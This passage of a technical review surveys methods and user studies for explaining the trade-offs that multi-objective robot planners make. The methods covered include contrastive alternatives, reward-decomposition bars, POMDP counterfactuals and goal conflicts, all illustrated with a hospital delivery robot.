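(These figures assume that explanations change the odds equally for both kinds of plan. The researchers found no significant sign that they don't.)

Converting the table to approval rates shows that, without explanations, a typical participant would approve 68% of the aligned plans and 56% of the misaligned ones, barely distinguishing between them. Garlan likewise reports that the control group tended to agree with the robot. With explanations, a typical participant would approve 89% of the aligned plans and 25% of the misaligned ones.

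Explanations also raised confidence by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.09 to 0.74), from a baseline of about 2.8. Misalignment had no detectable effect on confidence, so participants were about as confident on misaligned plans, even though they judged them badly. The researchers also combined correctness and confidence into one score, using the confidence rating as a positive number for right answers and a negative number for wrong ones. Explanations raised this score by 1.72 (interval 1.03 to 2.42) on a scale from −4 to 4. For misaligned plans, the model's estimated average rose from −0.24 to 1.48.

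### Did the alternatives give away the answer?

This is a better test than asking people whether they liked the explanations, because participants had to make the same judgement as an operator. But those who saw the alternatives could often get the answer by arithmetic. Suppose a participant's profile is $1 per minute, $200 per collision and $1 per private room, and the robot proposes Middle, which costs 8 + 6 + 1 = $15. A participant who sees Long in the explanation can work out that it costs 12 + 2 + 0 = $14, so Middle is not the best plan. A participant in the control group has to find Long on the map and estimate its risk from the obstacles.

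The first participant doesn't need to understand why the robot preferred Middle, or even to read the sentence about which gain was "not worth" which loss. A third group, given the same alternatives in a plain table, would have shown whether the sentences help participants more than the table does.

The result still matters because finding the alternatives is much of what makes an operator's decision hard, and the method finds them automatically. It is good evidence for showing people a few well-chosen alternatives, but weaker evidence that people who see them then understand the planner's reasoning.

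Comparing the robot's plan with alternatives can reveal a better one, but it can confirm that the robot's plan is the best only if the explanation covers every serious option. The software chooses each alternative using the robot's weights for the other objectives, so if those weights are wrong, the explanation may leave out the policy that the operator would like most. In the hospital example, the three comparisons happen to cover every route, but in a large building they wouldn't.

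Real operators also rarely have a cost profile. Somebody who can't say how many minutes of delay a collision is worth can't calculate a plan's total cost, and the study doesn't show how they would use the explanations. They might find "four minutes longer, two points safer" easier to judge than an abstract rate, but that is a guess. The maps all had the same layout and differed only in their obstacles and types of area. The crowd workers had nothing at stake, whereas a hospital operator knows the building, has other work to do and is responsible for any collision.

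### Explaining a route turn by turn

*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) compares individual moves along a route instead of whole policies. Explaining every move would be tedious, so the method looks for critical states, where the choice of move makes a large difference. It computes the expected result of each possible move, such as the distance left to travel, and treats a state as critical if the best and worst results differ by more than a threshold that the user sets. In the paper's example, a robot on square 10 of a grid can go east, with about 5.7 squares left to travel on average, or south, with about 9.7. The difference of 4 is above the threshold of zero, so square 10 is critical.

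The explanation can then give up to two reasons for going east. The first is based on what Chen and colleagues call responsibility, which is how much a move affects the outcome compared with the other available moves. Going south would add four squares, so the robot goes east "because it leads to the shortest route". The second is based on constrictiveness, which is how much a move restricts later choices. The method counts the options at the critical states still ahead. There are four after going east and two after going south, so east also leads to the most flexible route.

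These reasons all favour the chosen move, which is a problem for judging a trade-off. An operator might learn that the robot turns left at the lifts because that way is quicker, but not that turning right would be safer.

Chen and colleagues showed 100 people on Mechanical Turk routes on three maps, each with seven forms of explanation, ranging from none to a combination of everything. Participants rated how well they understood the information and how much they trusted it to be correct. Adding a reason to a move raised their ratings of understanding. Explaining only the critical states saved time but lowered understanding and trust compared with listing every move. The full list was preferred by 58% of participants and the shorter one by 26%, even though the omitted moves made no difference to the outcome. The researchers had predicted that combining critical states with both reasons would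 raise understanding. It didn't, but people went through this version much faster than the full list.

Participants gave these ratings of their own understanding, and nobody checked them against a task. Such ratings can be unreliable, since Sukkerd and colleagues' control group was fairly confident but could hardly tell good plans from bad ones.

### Alternatives that the operator proposes

An operator may already have an alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021), 15 people watched animations of three plans and wrote down their questions. Of the 168 questions, 151 were contrastive questions about decisions in the plan. The instructions probably contributed to the high share of such questions, because for two of the animations participants were told to ask only about the plan's decisions. But even without that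 restriction, 65 of the 67 questions about the other animation began with "why". Participants most often wanted to know why the plan included an action it could have left out, which accounted for 75 of the contrastive questions.

Krarup and colleagues turn each question into a constraint, add it to the planning model, solve the new problem and compare the two plans. If the hospital's operator asks why the robot uses the crowded passage, the constraint bans the passage. Suppose only Detour and Long avoid it. The planner keeps its usual weights and returns Long. The operator sees that Long takes four more minutes than the original plan, lowers the risk by two points and spares one private room. If four extra minutes is too long, the operator can add a limit of 11 minutes, and the planner returns Detour.

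Krarup and colleagues built this approach for planners that handle time and quantities but not probabilities. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends it to systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous change. *Interactive Explanation for Planning-Based Systems* (Zhao and Sukkerd, 2019) describes early work on "why" and "why not" questions for MDP planners with several objectives. Garlan adds that a constraint can also describe the order of events, such as the robot waiting until somebody moves an obstacle.

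The operator's plan may be better than the original, worse, or better on some objectives and worse on others. It may also be impossible, in which case Krarup and colleagues' software reports only that it found no plan. An added constraint can lead to a better plan because, on hard problems, a planner often runs out of time before it finds the best one. In their experiments, many of the constraints improved the plans for the harder problems by narrowing the search. A constraint can't improve the hospital robot's plan if its planner is exact, since Middle already has the lowest total. An operator who still prefers Detour disagrees with the planner's weights or with its figures.

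The operator also needs a practical way to state the alternative. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021) let the user specify a robot's path by setting points along it. If the path is impossible, the software finds a similar one that works and asks whether the user meant that one. The researchers concede that drawing paths is too hard for non-experts and too slow for urgent missions.

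For ships that steer themselves around other vessels, *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses familiar types of manoeuvre as the alternatives, such as a turn to port or a reduction in speed. The software compares its proposed manoeuvre with the lowest-cost one of a chosen type. In the prototype, the researchers chose the type. To keep the explanation short, the software reports only the cost on which the proposed manoeuvre has the biggest advantage, expressed as something a navigator can picture, such as how close another ship will come. In a first study with four experienced officers, the explanations seemed to help them understand the system's objectives.

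That brevity would be a problem in the hospital, because the operator wouldn't learn the plan's drawbacks. When comparing Middle with Long, the software would report that Middle is four minutes quicker, but it would omit the collision risk and the private room because Middle is worse on both.

### Tests of proposed alternatives

Krarup and colleagues tested their software with 20 volunteers. All of them could ask questions and see the resulting plans, but only half saw the differences and costs highlighted. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. Because both groups saw the alternative plans, the study tested the effect of highlighting, not whether the alternatives themselves help. It also did not measure whether participants could spot a bad plan.

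*A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (Liu, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) reports a larger test of the same idea. The planner schedules a home's appliances and battery to keep the energy bill low. Of 128 participants, 63 could ask for a different schedule and see how much it would add to the bill, while the other 65 saw only the recommended schedule. Each participant judged schedules for two fictional residents. Those who could ask for alternatives were more satisfied, with an average rating of 5.7 out of 7 against 5.3 for one resident and 5.6 against 5.0 for the other. They also rated the schedules as slightly easier to understand for both residents, but neither difference was statistically significant.

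Even the gain in satisfaction is hard to interpret. Participants who could ask questions had to ask at least five for each resident, and the planner took about two minutes for each new question. As a result, they spent a median of 55 minutes on the study, compared with 15 for the others. Some also found that the software misinterpreted their questions. When they asked why the washing machine ran at one time and not another, it sometimes added an extra wash to the schedule.

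In *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 22 people each reviewed six plans for a team of search-and-rescue robots. They could ask why a particular robot didn't have a particular task. The software would then work out the schedule and routes with the task assigned to that robot, report whether the change was possible, and list any differences in time larger than about 10%. The explanations significantly improved people's ability to find and fix errors.

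Schneider and colleagues allow for errors in the planner's model. For example, a person may have entered the wrong speed for a robot, and the planner would then optimize the plan for that speed. Their explanations therefore mention the robots' speeds as a possible reason when two robots take very different times over a task, so an operator who knows the robots can notice the mistake. In the hospital, tracing Middle's collision risk to the crowded passage would give the operator the same chance to correct the model.

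## Explaining a single action or stretch of behaviour

An operator who sees the robot turn left at its first junction may want to know why it turned there, not why it chose the whole of Middle. A turn matters mainly for what it leads to, so software assumes that the robot takes the action once and then follows its usual policy. The expected total of objective $i$ is then

$$Q_i(s,a) = c_i(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, J_i(s').$$

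In the hospital, each exit from the first junction commits the robot to one route. When time is measured from that junction, the values for the four exits are the rows of the original table.

### The fewest facts that prove the choice

Khan and colleagues put such predictions into sentence templates. Each sentence describes a situation relevant to the planner, gives the number of times the action is likely to lead to it, and adds, where true, that no other action has a higher (or lower) figure. In one example, a student is advised to take a certain pair of courses because this leads to completing all six required courses by the final term about 0.86 times, and no other pair has a higher figure. The figures are expected counts, so they can exceed 1. For a system that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands, the expected count of steps without a prompt was 12.71.

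One true sentence isn't enough to justify an action, because a bad action can still be the best in one respect, as Direct is the quickest route. Khan and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of facts for which the recommended action still beats every alternative when the software assumes that everything left out goes as badly as the model allows.

Suppose each hospital route always takes its mean time. The worst values in the model are then 12 minutes, three rooms and a certain collision, so with nothing stated, Middle has an assumed cost of 12 + 3 + 100 = 115. The software adds facts in order of how much they help:

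1. Middle avoids a collision 97% of the time, which lowers the cost to 12 + 3 + 3 = 18.
2. It takes 8 minutes, which lowers the cost to 14.
3. It passes only one private room, which lowers the cost to 12 and finally beats Long's 13.

The operator gets all three facts, so the method does not shorten the explanation here. It helps more in larger problems. For course advice, 134 of 182 explanations needed one sentence and the other 48 needed two, out of a possible four. For handwashing, 382 explanations needed two to six sentences out of a possible 19. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best, as Long is here.

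The 37 students in the user study rated three of these explanations each, giving 111 ratings. Students could understand the explanation without further information in 65 cases, and it helped with the decision in 79. They initially disagreed with 26 of the recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds about nine. Most of the remaining disagreements were about something missing from the model, such as a student's interests, so explaining the model could not have settled them. The study didn't test whether the students who changed their minds were right to do so.

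### Weighing advantages against disadvantages

An explanation can be shorter if it compares only two actions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues keep a separate value for each objective and subtract one action's values from the other's. They developed this method for systems that learn by trial and error, but it works equally well with values a planner computes.

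The values include the weights, so a minute, a percentage point of collision risk and a private room each count as 1. Positive numbers favour the turn for Middle:

| Alternative turn | Time | Collisions | Rooms | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3 | +5 | +2 | +4 |
| Detour | +2.5 | −1 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Long | +4 | −2 | −1 | +1 |

Software usually draws a row like this as a bar chart. Three bars are manageable, but a reward function can have more than ten parts, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a shorter explanation. Let $\Delta_i$ be the entry for objective $i$. The software adds up the disadvantages,

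$$d = \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i<0} |\Delta_i|,$$

and then finds the fewest advantages whose sum is greater than $d$. Against Direct, Middle's only disadvantage is 3 on time, and the 5 on collisions outweighs it without any help from the rooms. Against Long, the disadvantages come to 2 + 1 = 3, and the 4 on time is enough.

The explanation also lists the disadvantages that make all those advantages necessary. To find them, the software leaves out the smallest of the chosen advantages, adds up the rest, and looks for the fewest disadvantages whose total exceeds this sum. Suppose Direct took only 2 minutes. Middle would then lose 6 on time, so it would need its advantages on both collisions and rooms, which total 7, because collisions alone contribute only 5. The explanation would therefore give time as the reason both advantages are needed.

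When a single advantage is enough, any disadvantage passes this test, and the software lists the largest. When Middle is compared with Long, the largest disadvantage is the collision risk. The operator learns that Middle is quicker but riskier, and doesn't learn that Long avoids the private room. An operator who cares most about privacy needs the full row.

This explanation is shorter than one from Khan and colleagues' method because it uses the disadvantages the software predicts rather than the worst imaginable ones. But it depends just as much on the weights, so an operator can judge it only if the display also shows the minutes, percentage points and rooms behind the weighted figures.

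### One different turn is not a different plan

At the first junction, explaining the turn is the same as explaining the plan, because each exit fixes the rest of the route. Elsewhere the two explanations can differ. Suppose Detour requires a right turn at the lifts and another at the next junction, where the usual policy would go left towards the crowded passage. The values for the first right turn assume that the robot then returns to its usual policy, so they might correctly show an extra minute and no reduction in risk. An operator could easily conclude that there is no safer route, even though two right turns lead to one.

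In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) worked with a simulated car on a motorway. They first picked moments when the values of the car's possible moves differed most, and forced it to make one different move. The car returned to its original path so quickly that the two outcomes looked almost identical. Comparing whole plans avoids this problem because the entire policy changes.

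### When the system has learned its values

A planner with an MDP can compute these values from its model. A system that learns by trial and error can only estimate them. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that one popular learning method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), can get them wrong even with unlimited practice, because it learns the value for each objective as if the system would afterwards act for that objective alone.

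One test used a grid containing cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure. In the cell next to the treasure, the system kept pushing against a wall until time ran out, and it collected neither the gold nor the treasure. Taking the treasure would have ended the run. The total value of pushing against the wall was too high because it counted both rewards: one part was calculated as if the system would go on to fetch the gold, and another as if it would take the treasure.

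The proposed alternative updates every objective's value using the same next action, the one with the best total value across objectives. The separate values then provably converge to the correct ones if the system stores them in a table, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

Accurate values can also expose a badly designed reward function. In a simulated moon landing, shaping rewards for things like low speed and closeness to the pad governed almost every decision, and the penalty for crashing hardly mattered even near the ground. An expert could see this from the bars, but these demonstrations involved no user study.

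### Tests of reward bars

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested the bars on 124 people without AI training. At each of 14 decision points in a simple strategy game, participants predicted which of four objects a computer-controlled tank would attack. After each prediction, one group saw bars for the tank's expected rewards. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the scene that most affect those values. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, all participants described how the system made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

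Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars did better than people who hadn't (p = 0.012). However, people who saw bars also reported about half a standard deviation more mental demand on a standard workload questionnaire than people who saw only the maps (p = 0.007).

The results for participants' predictions were less encouraging. The bars helped at the three decision points that involved an enemy tank, but at another, everyone who had only the bars was wrong. At three more, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best, apparently because people tried to consider everything they had seen. A shorter report of the experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, adds that people with both explanations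 ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

The experiment also incidentally tested whether people notice wrong values. The system had sometimes attacked its own side at random during training, and its values still included penalties for this, even though the finished policy attacked its own side only when it had no other option. Only eight participants described the problem. All eight had seen the bars, so the bars made the error visible, but most people who saw them didn't mention it.

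In later studies, people had the easier task of judging which of two objectives matters more to a system. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 127 people for a simulated car and 159 people for the video game Pacman. In both cases, people answered more accurately when they saw reward-decomposition bars. One car had a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Depending on which scenes they saw, 44% or 55% of people with bars ranked these two correctly, compared with 18% or 26% of people without. Confidence and satisfaction did not rise to match.

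The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the bars, because people with bars saw still images and the others saw videos. The bars also nearly show the answer. For Pacman, the researchers decided which answers were correct partly from the values the bars show.

Amitai and colleagues combined bars with short videos showing what would have happened if the car had made its second-best move. In their first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three of the types that explain individual moves. The share of correct answers was:

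| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the car's driving only | 31% | not tested |
| Outcome videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Bars and outcome videos | 64% | 63% |

In the second study, 53% of participants ranked the combination last, although it helped them most. The absolute scores are hard to interpret. The sample question has two possible answers, so guessing should score about 50%, yet Amitai and colleagues describe the bars alone as better than guessing. The gap between the combination and the rest is clearer and appeared in both studies.

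Both research teams trained their systems with HRA, which can produce misleading values. Their results therefore show that people can read the bars, but not that the bars were accurate.

### When the robot cannot see everything

So far the robot has known its own state. Suppose instead that it can't tell whether the passage beyond the lifts is crowded until it gets there. The passage is crowded on one delivery in four. Crowding adds 8 percentage points to the collision risk, and otherwise the passage adds nothing. The average increase is 2 points, so Middle's overall risk is still 3%. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this kind of problem. The planner works with a belief, which is a probability for each state the robot might be in.

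An operator who later learns that the passage was crowded may ask why the robot didn't take Long. With hindsight, Middle's risk on that delivery was 9%, so its total cost was 18, compared with 13 for Long. But the robot didn't have this information at the junction, so the explanation has to compare the routes' average costs over everything that could have been true.

Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, do this for a simulated search robot. The user draws an alternative path, and the software calculates how often each option can expect to achieve the things that matter, which they call features. In their first case, finding a hidden target was worth 500 points and visiting a cell of interest was worth 3:

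| | Target found | Cell visited |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's policy | 0.731 | 0.036 |
| User's path | 0.296 | 0.684 |

Multiplying by the points gives about 366 for the planner's policy and 150 for the path the user drew. In the run the user saw, however, the target happened to be at the end of that path, which would have scored 334 to the policy's 270. Without the table, the user would have had good reason to think the robot had chosen badly.

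In the second case, the user wanted the robot to visit a valuable cell it had skipped. The features showed that neither option could reach the cell on the available battery and the drawn path was less than half as likely to find the target.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the user, because the planner's policy responds to what the robot detects on the way while the drawn path stays fixed. A person would probably change course too. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge this. They wrote their sample explanations by hand, left generating the wording automatically to future work, and evaluated the method on these two simulated cases rather than with people.

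### Explaining a stretch of behaviour

An operator may also ask about a habit, such as why the robot creeps along the ward corridor. TREX, a method by Rajapakse and colleagues, looks for recurring stretches of behaviour in a learned policy and estimates how each affects the trade-off between objectives. It works in four steps:

1. Record 25 runs of the policy under given weights, and cut them into overlapping stretches of 20 time steps.
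2. Use a neural network to turn each stretch into a list of numbers, and group similar stretches together.
3. Train one copy of the policy on all the recordings, and further copies that each leave out one group.
4. Compare how well the copies do on each objective.

If leaving out a group improves one objective and worsens another, that behaviour probably matters to the trade-off. TREX measures this with a score. Let $\Delta_i$ be the proportion by which objective $i$ falls when a group is left out, and $w_i$ its weight. The paper prints the score for two objectives as $|w_1\Delta_1 - w_2\Delta_1|$. This must be a misprint, because it is always zero when the weights are equal, and the reported scores aren't. The second term should use the second objective:

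$$|w_1\Delta_1 - w_2\Delta_2|.$$

The corrected formula matches every reported score for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, and seven of the nine for Ant, a four-legged one. The scores for the running robot HalfCheetah instead match $|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|$, with no weights. This matters when comparing the robots. For each one, the group with the highest reported score had these effects when left out:

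| Robot | Weights | First objective | Second objective | Reported score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.5, 0.5 | Speed +34% | Energy saving −15% | 0.488 | 0.244 |
| Ant | 0.25, 0.75 | Distance east–west −15% | Distance north–south −61% | 0.418 | 0.418 |
| Swimmer | 0.5, 0.5 | Speed −68% | Energy saving +4% | 0.363 | 0.363 |

HalfCheetah has the highest reported score but the lowest corrected one. Its result does make sense, though. Videos of the omitted group show small, slow hops, and without them the robot runs faster and uses more energy. (The paper's discussion section has this the wrong way round.)

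Ant did worse on both objectives, which looks more like a damaged policy than a shift in the trade-off. The score can't reliably distinguish the two, because with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, an equal 20% fall in both objectives would still score 0.1.

The copies also introduce error. With equal weights, the Swimmer copy trained on all the recordings was already 23% slower than the original policy. Leaving out either of two groups changed its speed by only slightly more, about 26%, so it's hard to know how much of that change came from the missing behaviour. Rajapakse and colleagues accept that the copies can differ from the original, and note that the amount of training needed rises with the number of groups. They interpreted each group by watching videos, and didn't test whether an operator could do the same.

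## Explaining which goals cannot be met together

An operator who would rather not think about weights can set requirements instead. Suppose the hospital requires that deliveries take at most 10 minutes on average, that the chance of a collision be at most 2%, and that the robot pass no private rooms, but the planner finds no policy that meets all three. If the software reports only this, as Krarup and colleagues' software does with impossible requests, the operator has to guess which requirement to give up.

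| Policy | At most 10 minutes | At most 2% collisions | No private rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | yes | no | no |
| Middle | yes | no | no |
| Detour | no | yes | no |
| Long | no | yes | yes |

Long meets both the collision limit and the privacy requirement, but no route meets the time limit together with either of them. The hospital therefore has two goal conflicts, time with collisions and time with privacy. A goal conflict is a set of requirements that no policy can meet together, but dropping any one of them leaves a set that some policy can meet. No policy can meet all three requirements either, but they don't count as a third conflict because this follows from either pair.

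A correction is a minimal set of requirements whose removal makes the rest achievable, so it must include at least one requirement from every conflict. The hospital has two corrections. It can drop the time limit, which leaves Long, or drop both the collision limit and the privacy requirement, which leaves Direct and Middle. The first gives up fewer requirements, but a ward that urgently needs its medicines might prefer the second.

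Some software instead shows what is still possible. In *RADAR-X* (2020), the user suggests actions for a plan, and the software can show the largest sets of those actions that still work together. For the hospital, the equivalent sets of goals would be the time limit alone, or the collision limit and privacy together.

A conflict between goals doesn't depend on the planner's weights, whereas the claim that a gain is "not worth" a loss does. No route within 10 minutes avoids private rooms, no matter how much anyone values avoiding them. An operator who disagrees with the weights can still use this fact, provided the model's figures are right.

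### Conflicts when outcomes are certain

Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, developed this kind of explanation for planners whose actions always have the expected result. A plan and a single alternative may differ in ways unrelated to the user's question, so their software looks for what all the alternatives have in common. If a user asks why the plan doesn't achieve some goal, the answer lists what every plan achieving that goal would have to give up.

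In one example, two trucks must deliver three packages to different places. One truck has 13 units of fuel and the other has none. That is enough to deliver any two packages but not all three, so the three deliveries form a single conflict. A user who asks why the plan doesn't deliver the first package learns that delivering it would mean not delivering at least one of the others. With 16 units of fuel, the trucks can deliver all three.

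A local explanation answers one such question, while a global explanation lists all the conflicts. Local explanations take less computing. To produce one, the software makes the goals in the question compulsory and looks for conflicts among the rest.

The software can find the conflicts by removing goals or by adding them. Systematic weakening starts with all the goals and uses a planner to check whether any plan achieves them. If none does, it removes one goal at a time and checks again. For the hospital, the full set of requirements fails and so do two of the three pairs, but each requirement can be met on its own, so the two failing pairs are the conflicts. Systematic strengthening starts with no goals and adds them until the planner can't find a plan. Weakening suits problems where most goals can be met together, and strengthening suits problems where few can. In the worst case, the computation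 needed for either method grows quickly with the number of goals, because 10 goals have 1,024 subsets and 20 have more than a million.

Eifler and colleagues tested both directions on 1,517 standard planning problems, allowing 30 minutes for each. They created conflicts by limiting the budget to a quarter, half or three quarters of the cost of the cheapest known plan that meets all the goals. The best version for each budget found every conflict in 1,026, 714 and 580 problems, respectively. A standard planner found the best plan for 828 of the original problems, so finding the conflicts was often about as feasible as planning.

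Most problems had few enough conflicts to read, but one had 3,060. Local explanations were much shorter. When a question named five goals, the average answer had fewer than seven conflicts in all but three families of problems.

Even a short list of conflicts can obscure a simple rule. In one card game, the software found four conflicts, each involving three of the four suits. A person would say that at most two suits can be finished. Eifler and colleagues leave it to future work to detect such patterns automatically.

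The goals can also concern how a plan works rather than what it achieves. A user might ask why a truck doesn't avoid a busy road and learn that, if it did, one truck could no longer deliver all the packages by itself. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) made the search much faster and extended it to requirements about the order of events.

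### Do conflicts help people find better plans?

*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) tested the explanations on crowd workers. Participants had up to 30 minutes to choose which wishes a plan should satisfy. Each wish was worth a fixed number of points, and a higher total earned a bigger bonus. After every attempt, they learned whether a plan existed and which wishes it satisfied. Half could also ask why a wish was missing or why no plan existed. Each of three settings had 100 participants: a parent's afternoon of errands and children's activities, a parcel service with limited fuel, and a Mars rover.

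In the parent's afternoon setting, people who could ask questions had significantly better plans throughout. In the parcel service setting, their lead became significant after 15 minutes. The rover setting had 102 conflicts, compared with 25 and 37 in the other two, and showed no significant difference. The gap there was wider among people who had already used the tool in another setting, but it still wasn't significant.

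The comparison probably favours the explanations somewhat, because the researchers excluded people who could ask questions but never did, and had no equivalent way to exclude uninterested people from the other group. A list of conflicts also leaves out some information that people want. When the researchers asked the group without explanations what they would have liked to know, 16% of the answers were about which wishes excluded each other, but another 14% were about the rules of the problem, such as whether a child could leave a guitar at the music lesson. The list also doesn't show why two goals conflict. A hospital operator would learn that 10 minutes and 2% cannot both be met, but not that the quicker routes lead through a crowded passage.

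### Requirements on averages and probabilities

Under uncertainty, a policy may satisfy "avoid thunderstorms" on one flight and violate it on the next. *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies* (Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2024) therefore turns each requirement into a bound that a policy either meets or doesn't. (SSP stands for stochastic shortest path problem, an MDP in which the system tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost.) Each bound sets either a minimum probability that some condition holds at the end or a maximum expected cost. The hospital's time limit is a maximum expected cost, and its collision limit is a minimum probability of 98% that the robot arrives without having hit anything.

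Their example is an aircraft on a small grid. Every move takes one unit of time and has a one-in-five chance of drifting a square to the left. The fastest policy takes 2.45 units on average, but the crew would also like to avoid thunderstorms and heavy traffic. The policy that is best at avoiding storms does so with a probability of about 0.78, but avoids traffic with a probability of only 0.168. Another policy lowers the first figure slightly, to 0.752, and raises the second to 0.36. With three possible limits on the expected time, the conflicts are:

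| Expected time at most | What this rules out |
|---|---|
| 3 | any chance of avoiding the storms |
| 5 | avoiding the storms with a probability above 0.752 |
| 8 | any chance of avoiding the storms, if the chance of avoiding traffic must be above 0.36 |

The last row is also true for time limits of 3 and 5. The software reports it only for 8, because anything impossible within 8 units of time is also impossible within less.

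Several limits on the same quantity are useful because a single limit doesn't show by how much a route fails. Detour misses the hospital's 10-minute limit by only half a minute, but it fails just as an hour-long route would. If the operator enters limits of 10, 11 and 12 minutes, the software reports that no route within 10 minutes has a collision risk of 2% or less, and that no route within 11 minutes avoids private rooms. The operator can then see that an 11-minute limit resolves the first conflict and a 12-minute limit resolves both. With limits of only 10 and 12 minutes, the software would not have revealed Detour, and the operator might have thought that greater safety requires two more minutes.

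### Whether to accept a coin flip

Steinmetz and colleagues consider only deterministic policies. If the planner may randomise, it can toss a coin between Middle and Long, which averages 10 minutes and a 2% risk and resolves the conflict between time and collisions. Time and privacy still conflict, because any mixture that is quicker than Long sometimes passes a private room. The corrections also change, because the hospital can now keep both the time and collision limits by dropping only the privacy requirement.

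Whether the operator should accept the coin flip depends on what the limits are for. Perhaps the hospital chose 2% to keep the total number of collisions down. The coin flip serves that purpose, since at 300 deliveries a week it causes about six collisions, compared with nine for Middle. But if the hospital meant that no single delivery should carry a risk above 2%, half of the deliveries break the rule, and the other half average more than 10 minutes.

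The hospital can also get the same averages without tossing a coin. If about half of its deliveries are urgent, the robot could take Middle for those and Long for the rest. This seems easier to defend, because each delivery has a reason for its route. The planner can find this policy only if its model records which deliveries are urgent.

An explanation should therefore state which policies a conflict covers. If the hospital robot is allowed to vary its route, the explanation should say that no single route meets both limits, not that meeting both is impossible.

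### Finding conflicts under uncertainty

Steinmetz and colleagues use a search similar to the one for certain outcomes:

1. Pick a set of requirements that the earlier results don't already settle. If some policy meets a 10-minute limit, for example, there is no need to test 11.
2. Test whether any policy meets the whole set, and record the result.
3. When every set is settled, report the least strict of the impossible ones.

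Their implementation checks the sets of goals in an order that makes each impossible set a genuine conflict as soon as the software finds it, so an operator can read the first conflicts while the search continues.

Each test solves a mixed-integer program much like Sukkerd and colleagues', but with a bound for each requirement and an extra binary variable for stopping. A policy might meet one requirement by stopping and another only by carrying on. Without this variable, the solver could choose between the two at random, stopping half the time and carrying on the other half.

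The software can instead compute the Pareto-optimal policies first. A set of requirements is achievable if at least one of these policies meets all the bounds, so each test becomes a quick lookup, like reading down the hospital's columns of yeses and noes. To find the policies, the software repeatedly minimises a weighted sum, requiring each new policy to beat every earlier one on at least one objective. Without this condition, it would miss Detour in the hospital example. With the hospital's weights, it finds Middle first and then Long. Detour comes third because it is safer than Middle and quicker than Long, and has a lower weighted sum than Direct, which comes last.

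The software also needs a minimum difference that counts as an improvement, which was 0.05 in their experiments. If the hospital's model stored collision risk as a probability, Detour's improvement over Middle would be only 0.01, and the software would miss Detour. Storing the risk in percentage points would avoid this. A smaller minimum would too, but it can greatly increase the number of policies to find.

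### Why explaining can be harder than planning

Testing a single requirement is no harder than ordinary planning. The planner optimises that quantity and compares the result with the limit. Direct, the quickest route, takes 5 minutes, so a 10-minute limit is achievable. Optimising one quantity at a time no longer works when there are two requirements. Direct is too risky, and Long, the safest route, is too slow, so the planner has to look for a policy between them that meets both limits.

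Steinmetz and colleagues prove that, when the policy must be deterministic and the model describes states by their variables, testing one requirement is EXP-complete, like probabilistic planning itself. EXP-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve in time exponential in the length of the description. Testing two or more requirements is NEXP-complete. For problems in NEXP, a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, but finding one may take longer. Unless the two classes are the same, explaining the conflicts is harder than finding a plan.

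If policies may randomise, the problem stays EXP-complete for any number of requirements. Randomised policies also make the problem easier when the model lists every state. It can then be solved in polynomial time, whereas deterministic policies make it NP-complete, which probably means that no method is fast in every case.

The benchmark results only partly match this theory. The researchers used 1,047 problems, with 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory for each. Adding up the results for the best version of each method gives:

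| Task | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Find the policy most likely to succeed | 921 |
| Find the conflicts, allowing randomised policies | 609 |
| Find the conflicts for deterministic policies, by search | 497 |
| Find the conflicts for deterministic policies, from the Pareto set | 355 |

Adding any requirements at all causes the largest drop. Requiring deterministic policies causes a smaller drop than the theory might suggest, at least in problems of this size.

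One group of problems, Beluga, comes from a real company. Components arrive at a site, go into first-in, first-out storage racks, and leave when a production line needs them. Nobody knows which component a line will request next. The company would like to serve every line, leave some racks empty and move few components between racks. The corresponding requirements are a minimum probability of serving all the lines (from 50% to 100%), a number of racks that must stay empty, and a maximum expected number of moves (from one to five).

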